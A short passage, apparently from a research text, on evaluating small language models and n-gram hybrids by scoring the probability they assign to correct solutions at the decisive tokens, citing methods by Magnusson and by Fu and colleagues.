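Small models are hard to test on current benchmarks, because a network of a few hundred million parameters would fail nearly every problem with or without an n-gram table. Researchers could instead measure the probability each model gives to correct solutions, as Magnusson and colleagues do, and count only the tokens where a wrong choice changes the result. They could find these tokens with the method Fu and colleagues used to compare two DeepSeek models. If a hybrid matched a larger model on these tokens, its improvement would go beyond remembering wording better.
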